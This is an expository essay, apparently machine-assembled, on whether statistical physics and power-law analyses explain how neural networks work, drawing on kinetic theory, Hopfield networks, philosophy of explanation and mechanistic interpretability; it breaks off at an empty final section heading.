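# Whether statistical physics can explain how learning machines work

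## The physics of learning machines and the argument against it

Statistical physics is the study of how systems with very many parts behave as a whole when nobody can follow each part. Physicists developed it for gases and magnets. Since the early 1980s, some have applied it to artificial neural networks, the learning machines behind image recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have found regularities familiar from physics, including power laws and abrupt transitions. Whether these regularities explain how a learning machine works is disputed. Sceptics think they describe averages, and that averages don't show how the network does what it does.

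### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes one list of numbers, say the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and turns it into another, say a score for "rabbit" and a score for "turtle". The work goes on in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, give the formal version, which comes down to one line per layer:

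x′ = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of activities in one layer and x′ the list in the next, W is the table of weights between them, b is a list of constant offsets, and φ is the fixed curve. Training adjusts the offsets too, so they can count as weights. Each neuron does only a simple calculation. The network's output depends on the weights, so the same layout can label photographs with one setting and produce gibberish with another.

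Training sets the network's weights using examples with known answers and a measure of error called the loss. A common loss for one example is ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the right answer and ŷ is the network's answer, and the training loss is its average over all the examples. In gradient descent, a program works out, for every weight, how the training loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation makes this calculation fast enough to be practical by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards.

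A network with a single weight, ŷ = wx, and a single example, x = 2, y = 6, shows the whole procedure. Starting from w = 1, the network outputs 2 and the loss is 8. The slope of the loss at that point is −(6 − 2) × 2 = −8, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training the largest networks adjusts trillions of weights at once. It also uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the descent jittery.

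Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a neural network's four ingredients (architecture, data, task and learning rule) are known, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. They think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay on their paper, contrasts this with ordinary physics, where people usually find the special cases first and the underlying law later. With neural networks, the lowest-level law is known from the start, but someone could use it to compute how every weight will change and still not know why the trained network labels a particular picture a rabbit.

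### From molecules to pressure

Nineteenth-century physicists had to close a similar gap between Newton's laws for a single molecule and the measured laws for a whole gas. For pressure, the derivation is short.

Take a cubic box with sides of length L, holding N molecules of mass m. A molecule that flies at a wall with speed vₓ and bounces straight back gives the wall a kick of 2mvₓ. It returns for the next kick after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average push is mvₓ²/L. Add the pushes of all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L². The pressure P is then Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where V is the volume and the angle brackets mean an average over molecules. Since no direction is special, the average of vₓ² is one third of the average squared speed, and

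PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

Mendoza (1961) remarks in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases* that all of this rests on the single assumption that impacts on the walls produce the pressure. If we also identify the temperature T with the average energy of motion, then ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, where k is a constant of nature. This gives the ideal gas law, PV = NkT.

The speeds of a gas's molecules affect its pressure only through their average squared speed. Goshen College's course notes *Kinetic theory of gases* stress that one need not know how the speeds are distributed, only that the distribution stays the same over time. A gas whose molecules all moved at 412 metres per second would exert the same pressure as one with half its molecules moving at 300 and half at 500.

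A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate specifies only a few aggregate quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, so an enormous number of microstates share each macrostate. An order parameter is one of a few numbers that summarise the state of a system with very many parts. The textbook example is the magnetisation of a magnet. Each atom acts like a tiny compass needle pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and the magnetisation is the average of these values. In hot iron the needles point up and down at random, so the average is zero. Below about 770 °C they begin to line up, and the average is no longer zero. A phase transition is a change of this kind, in which the collective behaviour switches at a particular value of some controlled quantity, such as temperature.

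The averages are reliable because there are so many parts. If N molecules move independently, random fluctuations in the pressure shrink as 1/√N relative to the pressure itself. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so its relative fluctuations are below one part in a hundred billion. Physicists call the idealised case of infinitely many parts the thermodynamic limit. In this limit the relative fluctuations vanish, and what is true of the typical gas is also true of any particular sample.

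To apply this to learning, Bahri and colleagues treat the training error as an energy, the weights as the variables that move, and the data as a fixed irregularity in the energy landscape. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, extend the correspondence. Noise from random batches corresponds to temperature, and having far more weights than the task seems to need corresponds to the thermodynamic limit. They add that the loss is not strictly an energy, since it depends on the data and can change when the training protocol does.

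One early result of the analogy with physics is an explanation of why gradient descent doesn't get stuck at a high loss, the way a ball rolling down a rugged hillside often stops in a high hollow. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, points out that the loss at a local minimum has to rise in every direction, and a large network has billions of directions. If a coin toss decided whether the loss rose or fell in each one, the chance that it rose in all of them would be vanishingly small. Nearly every flat spot high on the landscape is therefore a saddle point, with some way down. The coin toss is a simplification, and Huang and Deng caution that the assumptions behind the spin-glass version of this result remain unverified for practical networks. The reasoning is typical of the field in that it covers nearly all landscapes of a certain kind.

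The same researchers also use a wider set of tools, often called complex-systems methods. The simplest is a power-law fit. One plots two quantities on logarithmic axes, and if the points fall on a straight line, the relation is y = A·x^(−α), with the slope giving α. (With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in x cuts y tenfold.) Word frequencies in human languages roughly follow such a law, and so does the loss of large networks as they grow, a regularity known as a scaling law. Another method, coarse-graining, replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts the quantities of interest. For example, one can replace each three-by-three block of compass needles with one needle pointing the way most of them pointed, then ask what law the blocks obey.

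Emergence, a looser notion, refers to properties of a whole that none of its parts has. Ganguli introduces it with the physicist Philip Anderson's question of how water can be wet when its molecules are not. Phase transitions occur in neural networks as well as in iron. Bahri and colleagues describe one in networks with random weights. When the weights are small, two slightly different inputs become more alike with each layer. Once the weights exceed a critical size, the inputs diverge exponentially, as in a chaotic system.

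### From spin glasses to the Nobel Prize

Physicists came to neural networks through spin glasses, an obscure class of magnetic alloys. The interactions between atoms in a spin glass conflict, so almost no arrangement satisfies them all and the energy has many separate minima. The material never found a use, but in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used its mathematics to build a memory (Quanta Magazine, *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, 2025). Each of Hopfield's neurons either fired or did not, and the connection strengths placed an energy minimum at each stored pattern, so a network started near a pattern would usually settle into it. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski then gave the network a nonzero temperature and extra hidden neurons, and found a way for this "Boltzmann machine" to learn its connection strengths from data, while many physicists took up the questions Hopfield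 had left open (Miller, *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, 2024). *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) presented such networks to physicists as models of cooperative behaviour. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024).

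The programme remains active. Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026), in *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, teach its methods to newcomers, and Simon and colleagues want it to grow into a "learning mechanics", a physics-style theory of training. Boris Hanin, a Princeton researcher with a background in mathematical physics, compares the goal to the ideal gas law. In Princeton Engineering's *Statistics start to untangle AI networks*, he calls it "quite possible to describe broadly the large-scale properties of neural networks". Anyone can say that turning up the thermostat will raise the air pressure in a room, he observes, without being able to predict what a single molecule will do. Larger networks are easier to describe this way, because the law of large numbers gets stronger as networks grow. As a precedent, Hanin points out that tinkerers built the steam engine decades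 before the laws of thermodynamics were discovered, but that nobody would have got to the jet engine without those laws.

William Bialek, also at Princeton, is less sure that the analogy will prove useful. He told Miller that anyone who calls the abilities of neural networks emergent must also answer the question "what's the order parameter, and what is it that's emerged?" He left open whether physics would supply an answer.

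### The sceptical argument

Doubts about the whole approach usually surface in passing, in reviews and comment threads. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. To explain how a machine works is to give its mechanism: its parts, what each of them does, and the arrangement by which together they produce the behaviour.
2. Statistical physics and power-law analyses yield only relations among aggregate statistics, that is, quantities got by averaging or summing over many parts, inputs or training runs.
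3. The same relations hold for many different mechanisms, so they do not reveal which mechanism is present.
4. In materials such relations do explain, because the systems are simple in a way that trained networks are not.

Therefore, applied to learning machines, these methods describe and do not explain.

The first premise relies on what people ordinarily want when they ask how something works. Someone who asks how a door lock works wants to know how the right key lifts every spring-loaded pin to the same line so that the cylinder can turn. A complete table of which keys open which locks would be accurate and useful, but it would not answer the question. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that seeks this kind of answer for neural networks. It studies the features a trained network represents, the circuits that combine them, and the algorithms these circuits carry out.

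The sceptic can support the second premise with the physicists' own account of their work. Simon and colleagues write that the theories they champion "primarily seek to describe coarse aggregate statistics", and they concede that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Meaningful functions, they argue, are hard to describe mathematically, and they invite the reader to try writing down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. They propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics serves as the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability as the biology. A blunter reviewer on the forum LessWrong argues in *Quick paper review* that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and would therefore fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it achieved everything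 its advocates hope for.

An example from the discussion under that review illustrates the third premise. In a living brain, each firing neuron must, on average, set off about one other. With fewer, the activity dies out, and with more, it ends in a seizure. This is a real law about brains that can be derived with almost no knowledge of them, but it holds equally for a brain doing algebra and a brain remembering a tune. Average loss hides differences in the same way. Suppose two networks each read 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. One may fail on every 7 and get everything else right, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly, but both get the same score. Hopfield started from the same insensitivity to detail but saw it as an advantage. All materials carry sound, whatever the forces between their atoms, and he hoped that memory would be just as robust against small-scale detail.

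Without the fourth premise, the argument would also count against kinetic theory. The gas law, too, relates aggregate quantities and holds for many arrangements of molecules, yet hardly anyone would say that kinetic theory fails to explain pressure. HyperPhysics' *Kinetic Theory*, a physics reference page, presents gases as a model case of statistical methods giving precise and dependable results. The sceptic therefore needs a difference between gases and networks, and finds it in how little the arrangement of a gas matters. Swapping the velocities of two molecules leaves the pressure unchanged, whereas swapping two weights in a trained network may change its behaviour. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay that applies ecologists' work to AI, relays the related suggestion that most ecosystems are not mixed thoroughly enough for a purely statistical treatment, because it matters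 too much which organisms are next to each other.

A defender of the physicists could dispute every step of this argument. Mechanism may not be the only kind of explanation, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, calling it a mere assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a human could grasp. A defender could also say that some physical theories already go beyond aggregates and predict which features a network will learn. Someone who accepts that a law fits many mechanisms can still argue that it rules out many others, or that what the remaining mechanisms have in common is what needed explaining. The contrast between simple materials and complicated networks can also be questioned, since real solids can have defects or be composites, and trained networks may turn out to be more orderly than they look.

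## Explanation, description and prediction

The sceptical argument assumes that explaining how a machine works means giving its mechanism. Whether that is right depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science were already debating in the 1940s.

A description records what happened, or what regularly happens. A prediction extends a pattern to a case that nobody has observed yet. An explanation gives the reason for the case or the pattern. A fisherman with a good tide table has a description of the tides and can use it to predict them very accurately without knowing that the moon affects them.

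### Predicting without explaining

The leading view in the mid-twentieth century was that explanation and prediction are closely related. Its best-known advocate, Carl Hempel, held that we explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the circumstances or, if the law is statistical, by showing that the event was very probable. On this view, a prediction is the same reasoning done in advance. Everyday examples raised problems for this "covering-law" account.

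When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, using the same law and equally valid logic, but nobody thinks the pole is that tall because of its shadow.

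The barometer is a similar case. A sharp fall in its reading is a good sign of a storm, but falling air pressure causes both. Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the storm would come even if someone destroyed every barometer. Craver (2006) notes in *When mechanistic models explain* that one could also predict the sunrise from a model of a rooster's daily rhythm, though the model would not explain why the sun rises.

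Real science has cases like these too. Kepler's third law relates a planet's year T to its distance a from the sun by T² = Ka³, where K is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far out as the Earth, so its year should last about 11.9 of ours, and it does. Kepler had no good account of why. Newton did. For a circular orbit, the sun's pull GMm/a² has to supply exactly the force 4π²ma/T² that keeps a planet of mass m on its circle, and setting the two equal gives

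T² = (4π²/GM) a³

Kepler's constant K depends on M, the mass of the sun. From this, but not from Kepler's law alone, we can work out that planets at the same distances from a sun four times as heavy would have years half as long, and explain why the moons of Jupiter obey the same law with a different constant.

Simon and colleagues compare the scaling laws of neural networks to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, as simple empirical laws. Kepler's laws went unexplained until Newton, so the comparison implies that the scaling laws still need an explanation. It also suggests some hope of finding one, because Kepler's laws gave Newton something definite to explain. They say learning mechanics should eventually derive even its interim assumptions from first principles.

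### Woodward: what would change if something were changed

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if certain other things had been different. On this account, air pressure can help explain the weather but a barometer reading cannot, because we could in principle change the weather by changing the air pressure, but not by moving the barometer's dial.

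Woodward's example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At a distance r from a wire carrying charge λ per metre, the field is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where ε₀ is a constant of nature. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Coulomb's law, from which the formula follows, also gives the field if the wire were bent into a circle or wound into a coil. The calculation also shows that the field is the same whether the wire is copper or iron.

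The changes in question must be what Woodward calls interventions. An intervention to test whether X explains Y must change X in a way that affects Y only through X and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Sawing two metres off the flagpole is an intervention on its height, and it shortens the shadow. Shortening the shadow with a floodlight does not change the pole's height. A natural process with the right causal history can also be an intervention.

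A relation that keeps holding under at least some interventions of this kind is invariant. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but slipping in a penny will not turn it into a dime, so the generalisation does not explain why any coin is a dime. Woodward also separates invariance from breadth. A generalisation may correctly describe many different systems and still break down when someone deliberately changes one of its quantities. This distinction matters for the physics of learning, where researchers often cite the number of networks that a curve fits in its favour. On Woodward's account, that number is irrelevant until someone has deliberately changed one of the quantities and checked that the curve still holds.

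Invariance and explanation both come in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, consider a rule of thumb that a plant's height rises in proportion to the water and fertiliser it receives. The rule is reliable within limits and explains a little, but it fails if the gardener gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would still hold in such cases, so it would explain more deeply. Similarly, Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the Earth's surface but would fail on Mars, while Newton's theory works in both places because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables.

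By this standard, even Kepler's third law explains something. If a planet moved to a wider circular orbit, its year would lengthen by the amount the law gives. The explanation is shallow because the law doesn't cover how the year would change if the sun were heavier. Woodward regards answers to a range of such questions as sufficient for explanation, even without a description of the system's parts.

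### The mechanists: showing the parts at work

A second group of philosophers, the mechanists, drew on biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is how one nerve cell signals to the next. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. They hold that describing this process explains it, provided no step is missing. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, an explanation that doesn't name the activity behind each arrow is incomplete.

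The case that shows most clearly what mechanists want is an equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It describes the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, and it draws on ordinary physics such as Ohm's law. The total current through the cell's membrane is a sum of terms, of which the one for sodium is

G·m³h·(V − V_Na)

Here G is the membrane's maximum sodium conductance, V is the voltage and V_Na is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing. The factor m³h, which changes with voltage and time, is the fraction of that conductance available at each moment. With similar terms for the other currents, the equation yields the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, and it contributed to a Nobel Prize.

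Hodgkin and Huxley thought of m³h as the probability that three particles in the membrane have moved into position to let sodium through while a fourth is not blocking the way. But they warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for this picture, since equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the pulse just as well. In the following decades, Bertil Hille and others worked out that the membrane contains protein channels and how these channels open and close. Craver argues that until then, scientists had a superb summary of the measurements but no explanation of the pulse.

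Craver may judge the Hodgkin-Huxley equation a little too harshly. Some of its features turned out to match features of the channels, which Craver attributes to luck. A physicist might reply that a formula that fits so much data has probably captured something about what produces the data. Still, Hodgkin and Huxley agreed with the mechanists about the equation's limits.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Siegel and Craver point out that this requires only some detail about the mechanism, and that more detail does not automatically make a better explanation.

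Not everyone accepts the sceptic's premise that explaining something requires describing its mechanism, even for brains. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that neuroscientists use to explain and argues that the mechanists' framework has no room for it, because the model explains by showing which details make no difference. The premise also goes further than the mechanists' own founding paper, in which Machamer and colleagues confined themselves to molecular biology and neurobiology and stated that they did not take all explanations to be descriptions of mechanisms.

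### Both tests on the gas law

The gas law, PV = NkT, is a good test case because everyone knows it works. Siegel and Craver, who are mechanists, give the example of Anna, who warms a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. They see nothing wrong with using the gas law to explain the pop. If the gas warms from 300 to 330 kelvin at roughly constant pressure, its volume grows by a tenth, and the balloon would not have popped if Anna had switched the dryer off sooner. We can therefore use the law to answer Woodward's kind of question, about what would have happened if conditions had been different.

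The ideal gas law passes this test only in part, though. It breaks down when a gas is dense. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and their attraction to each other, holds over a wider range, so Hitchcock and Woodward count it as more explanatory. The ideal gas law also has the flagpole problem, because the formula doesn't show which quantity is the cause and which is the effect. In a sealed steel tank, heating the gas raises the needle of the pressure gauge, but pushing the needle up by hand will not warm the gas. The person using the law has to know this already.

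Now suppose someone asks why gases expand when heated at all. Here the law is useless, because it is a precise statement of the very thing that needed explaining. Siegel and Craver compare it to the old joke that a sleeping pill works by its "dormitive virtue". Pressure, volume and temperature belong to the gas as a whole, and N merely counts the molecules. No variable in the formula stands for a part doing something, so the law fails the mechanists' test. (It may be valuable all the same. Woody (2013), in *How is the Ideal Gas Law Explanatory?*, sees part of its use in teaching chemists how to think about gases.)

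Kinetic theory explains why a gas expands when heated. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and push any movable wall outwards. This explanation describes parts and what they do, and it also ends in an average over molecules. A theory that uses averages can therefore still satisfy a mechanist, as long as the averages are over parts whose activities bring about the result.

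A mechanist might still find the gas a poor example of a mechanism. Craver expects the parts of a mechanism to be organised, so that swapping them at random disturbs the whole. A gas fails that test, which is why the sceptic counts it as simple in the fourth premise.

### Four questions about a trained network

Whether the gas law explains anything depended on what Anna wanted to know. The same goes for neural networks. Take a network that labels photographs as rabbits or turtles. At least four things about it might need explaining:

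- Why did training succeed, in the sense of bringing the loss down?
- Why does the network do well on photographs that were not in its training data?
- How does this particular network, with these weights, get from a photograph to a label?
- Why did it label this one rabbit a turtle?

"How does it work?" can mean any of them, and writers switch between them without noticing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, open by asking how and why networks "produce the outputs they do", which is a question about a finished network. Simon and colleagues complain that no unified framework explains "why or how" networks learn to perform so well, which is mostly a question about training and performance on new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to explain how networks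 generalise (cope with new data) by examining the individual model's internal computations. These are all reasonable aims, but critics can easily fault a physicist who has explained why training succeeds for not explaining how the network recognises rabbits, which the physicist never set out to do.

The force of the sceptic's premise depends on the question. The success of training is a fact about a process that very many networks go through. The argument that most flat spots high on the loss landscape are saddle points bears directly on that success. It involves no reference to ears or shells, since a network has no ear detectors when training starts. If gradient descent counts as the mechanism of training, then the physicists are already studying a mechanism, and the premise is no objection to their work.

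Explaining why networks perform well on new data takes more than one kind of answer. If a network that has learned to add carries digits the way a schoolchild does, that explains why it gets unfamiliar sums right, whereas a network that had memorised its examples would get them wrong. We have to look inside the network to know whether it carries digits. But the procedure inside one network does not explain why training so often produces networks that generalise when other settings of the weights would fit the examples equally well. To explain that, we have to study which settings training tends to find.

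One can partly explain the mislabelled rabbit without looking inside the network. If cropping a wet rock out of the photograph changes the label from "turtle" to "rabbit", then the rock made the difference, and on Woodward's account this is already an explanation. Tracing the rock's effect through the network would explain more. With a chatbot, the reason for an output may even lie outside the network, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, people usually deal with a larger system that may include tools, automated prompts or several models.

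The premise is strongest for the remaining question of how this particular network gets from photograph to label. Two networks can give the same label to every photograph through different steps. Asking how one of them does it means asking which steps it takes, and even an exact relation between inputs and outputs cannot settle that. Read this way, the premise is close to true by definition. It is also much narrower than it looked, because a theory that fails to answer this question may still explain a good deal about learning machines.

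### Marr's levels and the search for the algorithm

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, located this narrower question more precisely by distinguishing three levels at which one can understand anything that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a shop till, the computational level is addition, the algorithm might be to add column by column and carry, and the implementation might be gears or transistors. The levels are partly independent, so one can know that a till adds, and have a list of every gear in it, without having worked out whether it adds column by column.

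*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) applies this scheme to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Training rewards them for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the computational level is clear enough. The implementation is also well understood, since it consists of multiplying tables of numbers on known hardware. The algorithm is not known. Kelly compares calling such a model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the drainage system.

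In a few cases researchers have found part of the algorithm. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Kelly cites the discovery that 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, work in seven groups to do this. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "John", and others copy the remaining name to the end. This is the kind of thing Machamer and colleagues meant by a mechanism. Kelly's reservation is that many such findings would still be a list of parts, not yet a theory of how the whole model works.

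Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that the explanations mechanistic interpretability seeks must have four features. They must be model-level, meaning that they concern the network itself and not the surrounding software. They must be ontic, meaning that they refer to things really present in the network, not to convenient fictions. They must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from input to output. And they must be falsifiable, so that evidence could show them to be wrong. For example, the claim that a certain neuron detects rabbits' ears can be tested by silencing the neuron and checking whether the network still responds to ears.

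They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 99. A stored table of all 10,000 sums would give the same answers, and so would the schoolchild's method of carrying, so both are behaviourally faithful. An explanation is faithful in the stronger, explanatory sense only if its intermediate steps match the activity in the network's successive layers. This criterion applies Hodgkin and Huxley's warning that matching the output is not enough.

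Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with "nomological" ones, which appeal to general laws. By their definition, much of the physics of learning falls outside mechanistic interpretability, but it can still be explanatory, and they don't claim otherwise. They also acknowledge assuming what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. If this conjecture is false, the premise would set a standard that no human account of these networks could meet.

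Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model contains a single ideal explanation, though they grant that how precisely to state it depends on one's purpose. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a uniquely right way to divide a network into parts. They mention the sparse autoencoder, a popular technique for finding features, where the experimenter's choices affect how many features it finds and how fine-grained they are. Biologists accept this kind of choice. A nerve cell that counts as one part in an account of a reflex is itself a mechanism with many ion channels, and neither level is the real one. Williams and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, at least until someone finds a principled way to choose between finer and coarser features.

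They also object to a sharp line between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. A pattern of mistakes can rule out some algorithms before anyone has looked inside the system, and looking inside does not always reveal the mechanism, as neuroscientists have found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies bottlenecks that recur in both neuroscience and interpretability when researchers try to infer mechanisms from observations, and proposes principles for more rigorous inference. So sceptics who demand a mechanism are asking for something that interpretability researchers themselves find hard to establish.

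### What a physical theory would have to deliver

On Woodward's account, a physical theory of learning must relate quantities that someone can change, and the relation must still hold when they are changed. Suppose a survey of published networks showed that larger ones have lower loss. The teams that build larger networks usually also have more data and more experience, so size might be correlated with low loss without causing it. To test this, researchers can train the same kind of network on the same data at several sizes, changing nothing else, and see whether the loss matches the prediction. Such experiments are far easier with neural networks than with economies or brains. One practical goal that Simon and colleagues set for their theory is to reduce the trial and error in choosing settings such as the step size, which requires knowing how changing a setting affects training. A theory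 whose predictions held in such experiments would explain why training went as it did, and the explanation would be deeper the more kinds of change the theory survived.

Woodward's account is harder to satisfy when the question is how a particular network gets its answers. The theory would then need variables that represent something inside that network, and would have to predict how the answers change when an experimenter alters what those variables represent.

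The mechanists ask for this and also want to know what the altered thing is and what it does. The variables in an explanation must correspond to parts of the network, though these need not be single neurons. Given what Williams and colleagues argue about levels, a large group of neurons or a pattern of activity across a whole layer could count as a part. Under Craver's criteria for telling real parts from useful fictions, researchers should be able to detect such a part by several independent methods and use it to change other things in the network. A coarse variable could meet these criteria, but average loss could not, because it measures how well the whole network performs and doesn't correspond to anything inside it.

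Simon and colleagues want their theory to cover a network's hidden representations and final weights as well as its training. If it could predict which features the network's neurons will come to detect, and how later layers combine them into an answer, a mechanist would have no remaining objection. If it predicted the features but not how the network uses them, it would be what Craver calls a sketch, an account that names some of the parts and leaves a gap for the rest.

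## What average-case theories of learning calculate

We can check the sceptic's second premise, that statistical physics yields only relations among aggregate statistics, by looking at what some of the theories contain. Most are average-case theories, which predict what typically happens when the data or the starting weights are random. They don't cover the worst case or the peculiarities of any one network.

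### Memories in a Hopfield network

Hopfield's memory network of 1982 is a useful first case because Hopfield designed its mechanism, so nobody had to discover it. Each of the N neurons has the state +1 (firing) or −1 (silent), and a memory is a list of N such states. The connection strengths follow a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. For each stored memory, the connection between two neurons goes up by 1/N if they have the same state in that memory and down by 1/N if they don't. To recall a memory, each neuron repeatedly adds up the states of the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total as its new state.

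Suppose the network's N neurons are in one of its P stored patterns. That pattern pushes every neuron towards its correct state with a strength of about 1. If the other patterns are random, they push towards the correct state as often as away from it, so together they add noise of typical size √(P/N). A neuron flips to the wrong state when this noise outweighs the push from the current pattern. With 1,000 neurons and 50 patterns, the noise is about 0.22, and each neuron's chance of flipping is around four in a million. With 138 patterns, the noise is about 0.37, and three or four of the 1,000 neurons flip straight away.

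Those few errors weaken the push on all the other neurons, which may cause more errors. Calculating where this ends requires a mean-field theory, in which each neuron responds to the combined effect of all the others, and that effect must equal the sum of their responses. The order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for none. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, recount that Hopfield used a simple argument about signal and noise to put the limit at roughly 0.14 patterns per neuron, and that Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky then did the full calculation. Up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, there is a self-consistent solution with an overlap close to 1. Beyond that, this solution disappears, the errors multiply and the memory is lost. Making the neurons noisier, which corresponds to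 raising the temperature, also destroys recall.

The capacity is an aggregate statistic, and we can't use it to find out what a network has stored, since 50 faces and 50 tunes count the same. But the calculation starts from the neurons, the connections and what they do. Like kinetic theory, it takes a mechanism as given and derives what the mechanism can achieve. It also explains in Woodward's sense, because it covers what would happen if we added patterns, removed neurons or increased the noise. Its weak point is the assumption that the patterns are random. Real photographs of faces resemble each other, so their pushes don't cancel as completely, and a network using Hebb's rule would hold fewer of them.

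A second classic result fits the sceptic's description much better. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida asked how many random patterns such a network could hold if we could choose any connection weights. They treated each pattern as a constraint on the weights and calculated the volume of weight settings that satisfy every constraint. The typical volume shrinks to zero at two patterns per neuron, which is therefore the limit. The calculation assumes no mechanism beyond the single neuron's sum and doesn't reveal one. It shows that suitable settings exist, but not what any of them looks like.

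Averaging over all the settings that fit the data can also mislead. Gabrié and colleagues describe a single neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Most of the settings that fit are isolated, with no other solution nearby, but efficient training programs instead find rare regions crowded with solutions, and these solutions also do better on new data. An average over everything that fits would therefore describe networks that training almost never produces, which is a good reason for a theory to model the training process itself.

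### Students and teachers

Physicists often study average-case learning with a setup in which one network, the teacher, labels random examples, and another, the student, learns from them. In the simplest version, each network is a single neuron that outputs yes or no. The student's error rate on new examples then depends only on the angle between its list of weights and the teacher's. At 90 degrees, the student does no better than chance. At 60 degrees it gets a third of new examples wrong, and at 18 degrees a tenth.

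Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) explain in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* that two numbers are enough to follow this student through training, even if it has a million weights. One is the overlap of its weights with the teacher's, and the other is their overlap with themselves, which measures their size. When there are many inputs, the two numbers obey a pair of equations that contain no other variables. A huge number of different students lie at 60 degrees from the teacher and make their mistakes on different examples, but the theory does not distinguish between them, as the sceptic would expect.

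In a network with more neurons, some of the aggregate statistics also describe what individual neurons do. Suppose a student with 10,000 inputs and four hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) learns from a teacher with two. The student has 40,004 weights, but 28 numbers are enough to predict its performance. Eight of them are the overlaps between each student neuron and each teacher neuron, and each overlap is a sum over 10,000 weights. If the student's third neuron overlaps strongly with the teacher's first and hardly at all with the teacher's second, it does roughly what the teacher's first neuron does. Four more of the 28 numbers give the weight of each hidden neuron in the final answer. Together, the overlaps and these four weights come close to what a mechanist would ask for, which is a description of the parts, what each does and how they combine.

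The second premise conflates being an aggregate over weights with belonging only to the whole network. Average loss does belong only to the whole, but other aggregates over weights can belong to a single part. The physicists' actual difficulty is that they have to know the teacher, and nobody can write down the teacher for telling rabbits from turtles. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that more theoretical work is needed on how to find the relevant overlaps without a teacher.

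### A network solved from start to finish

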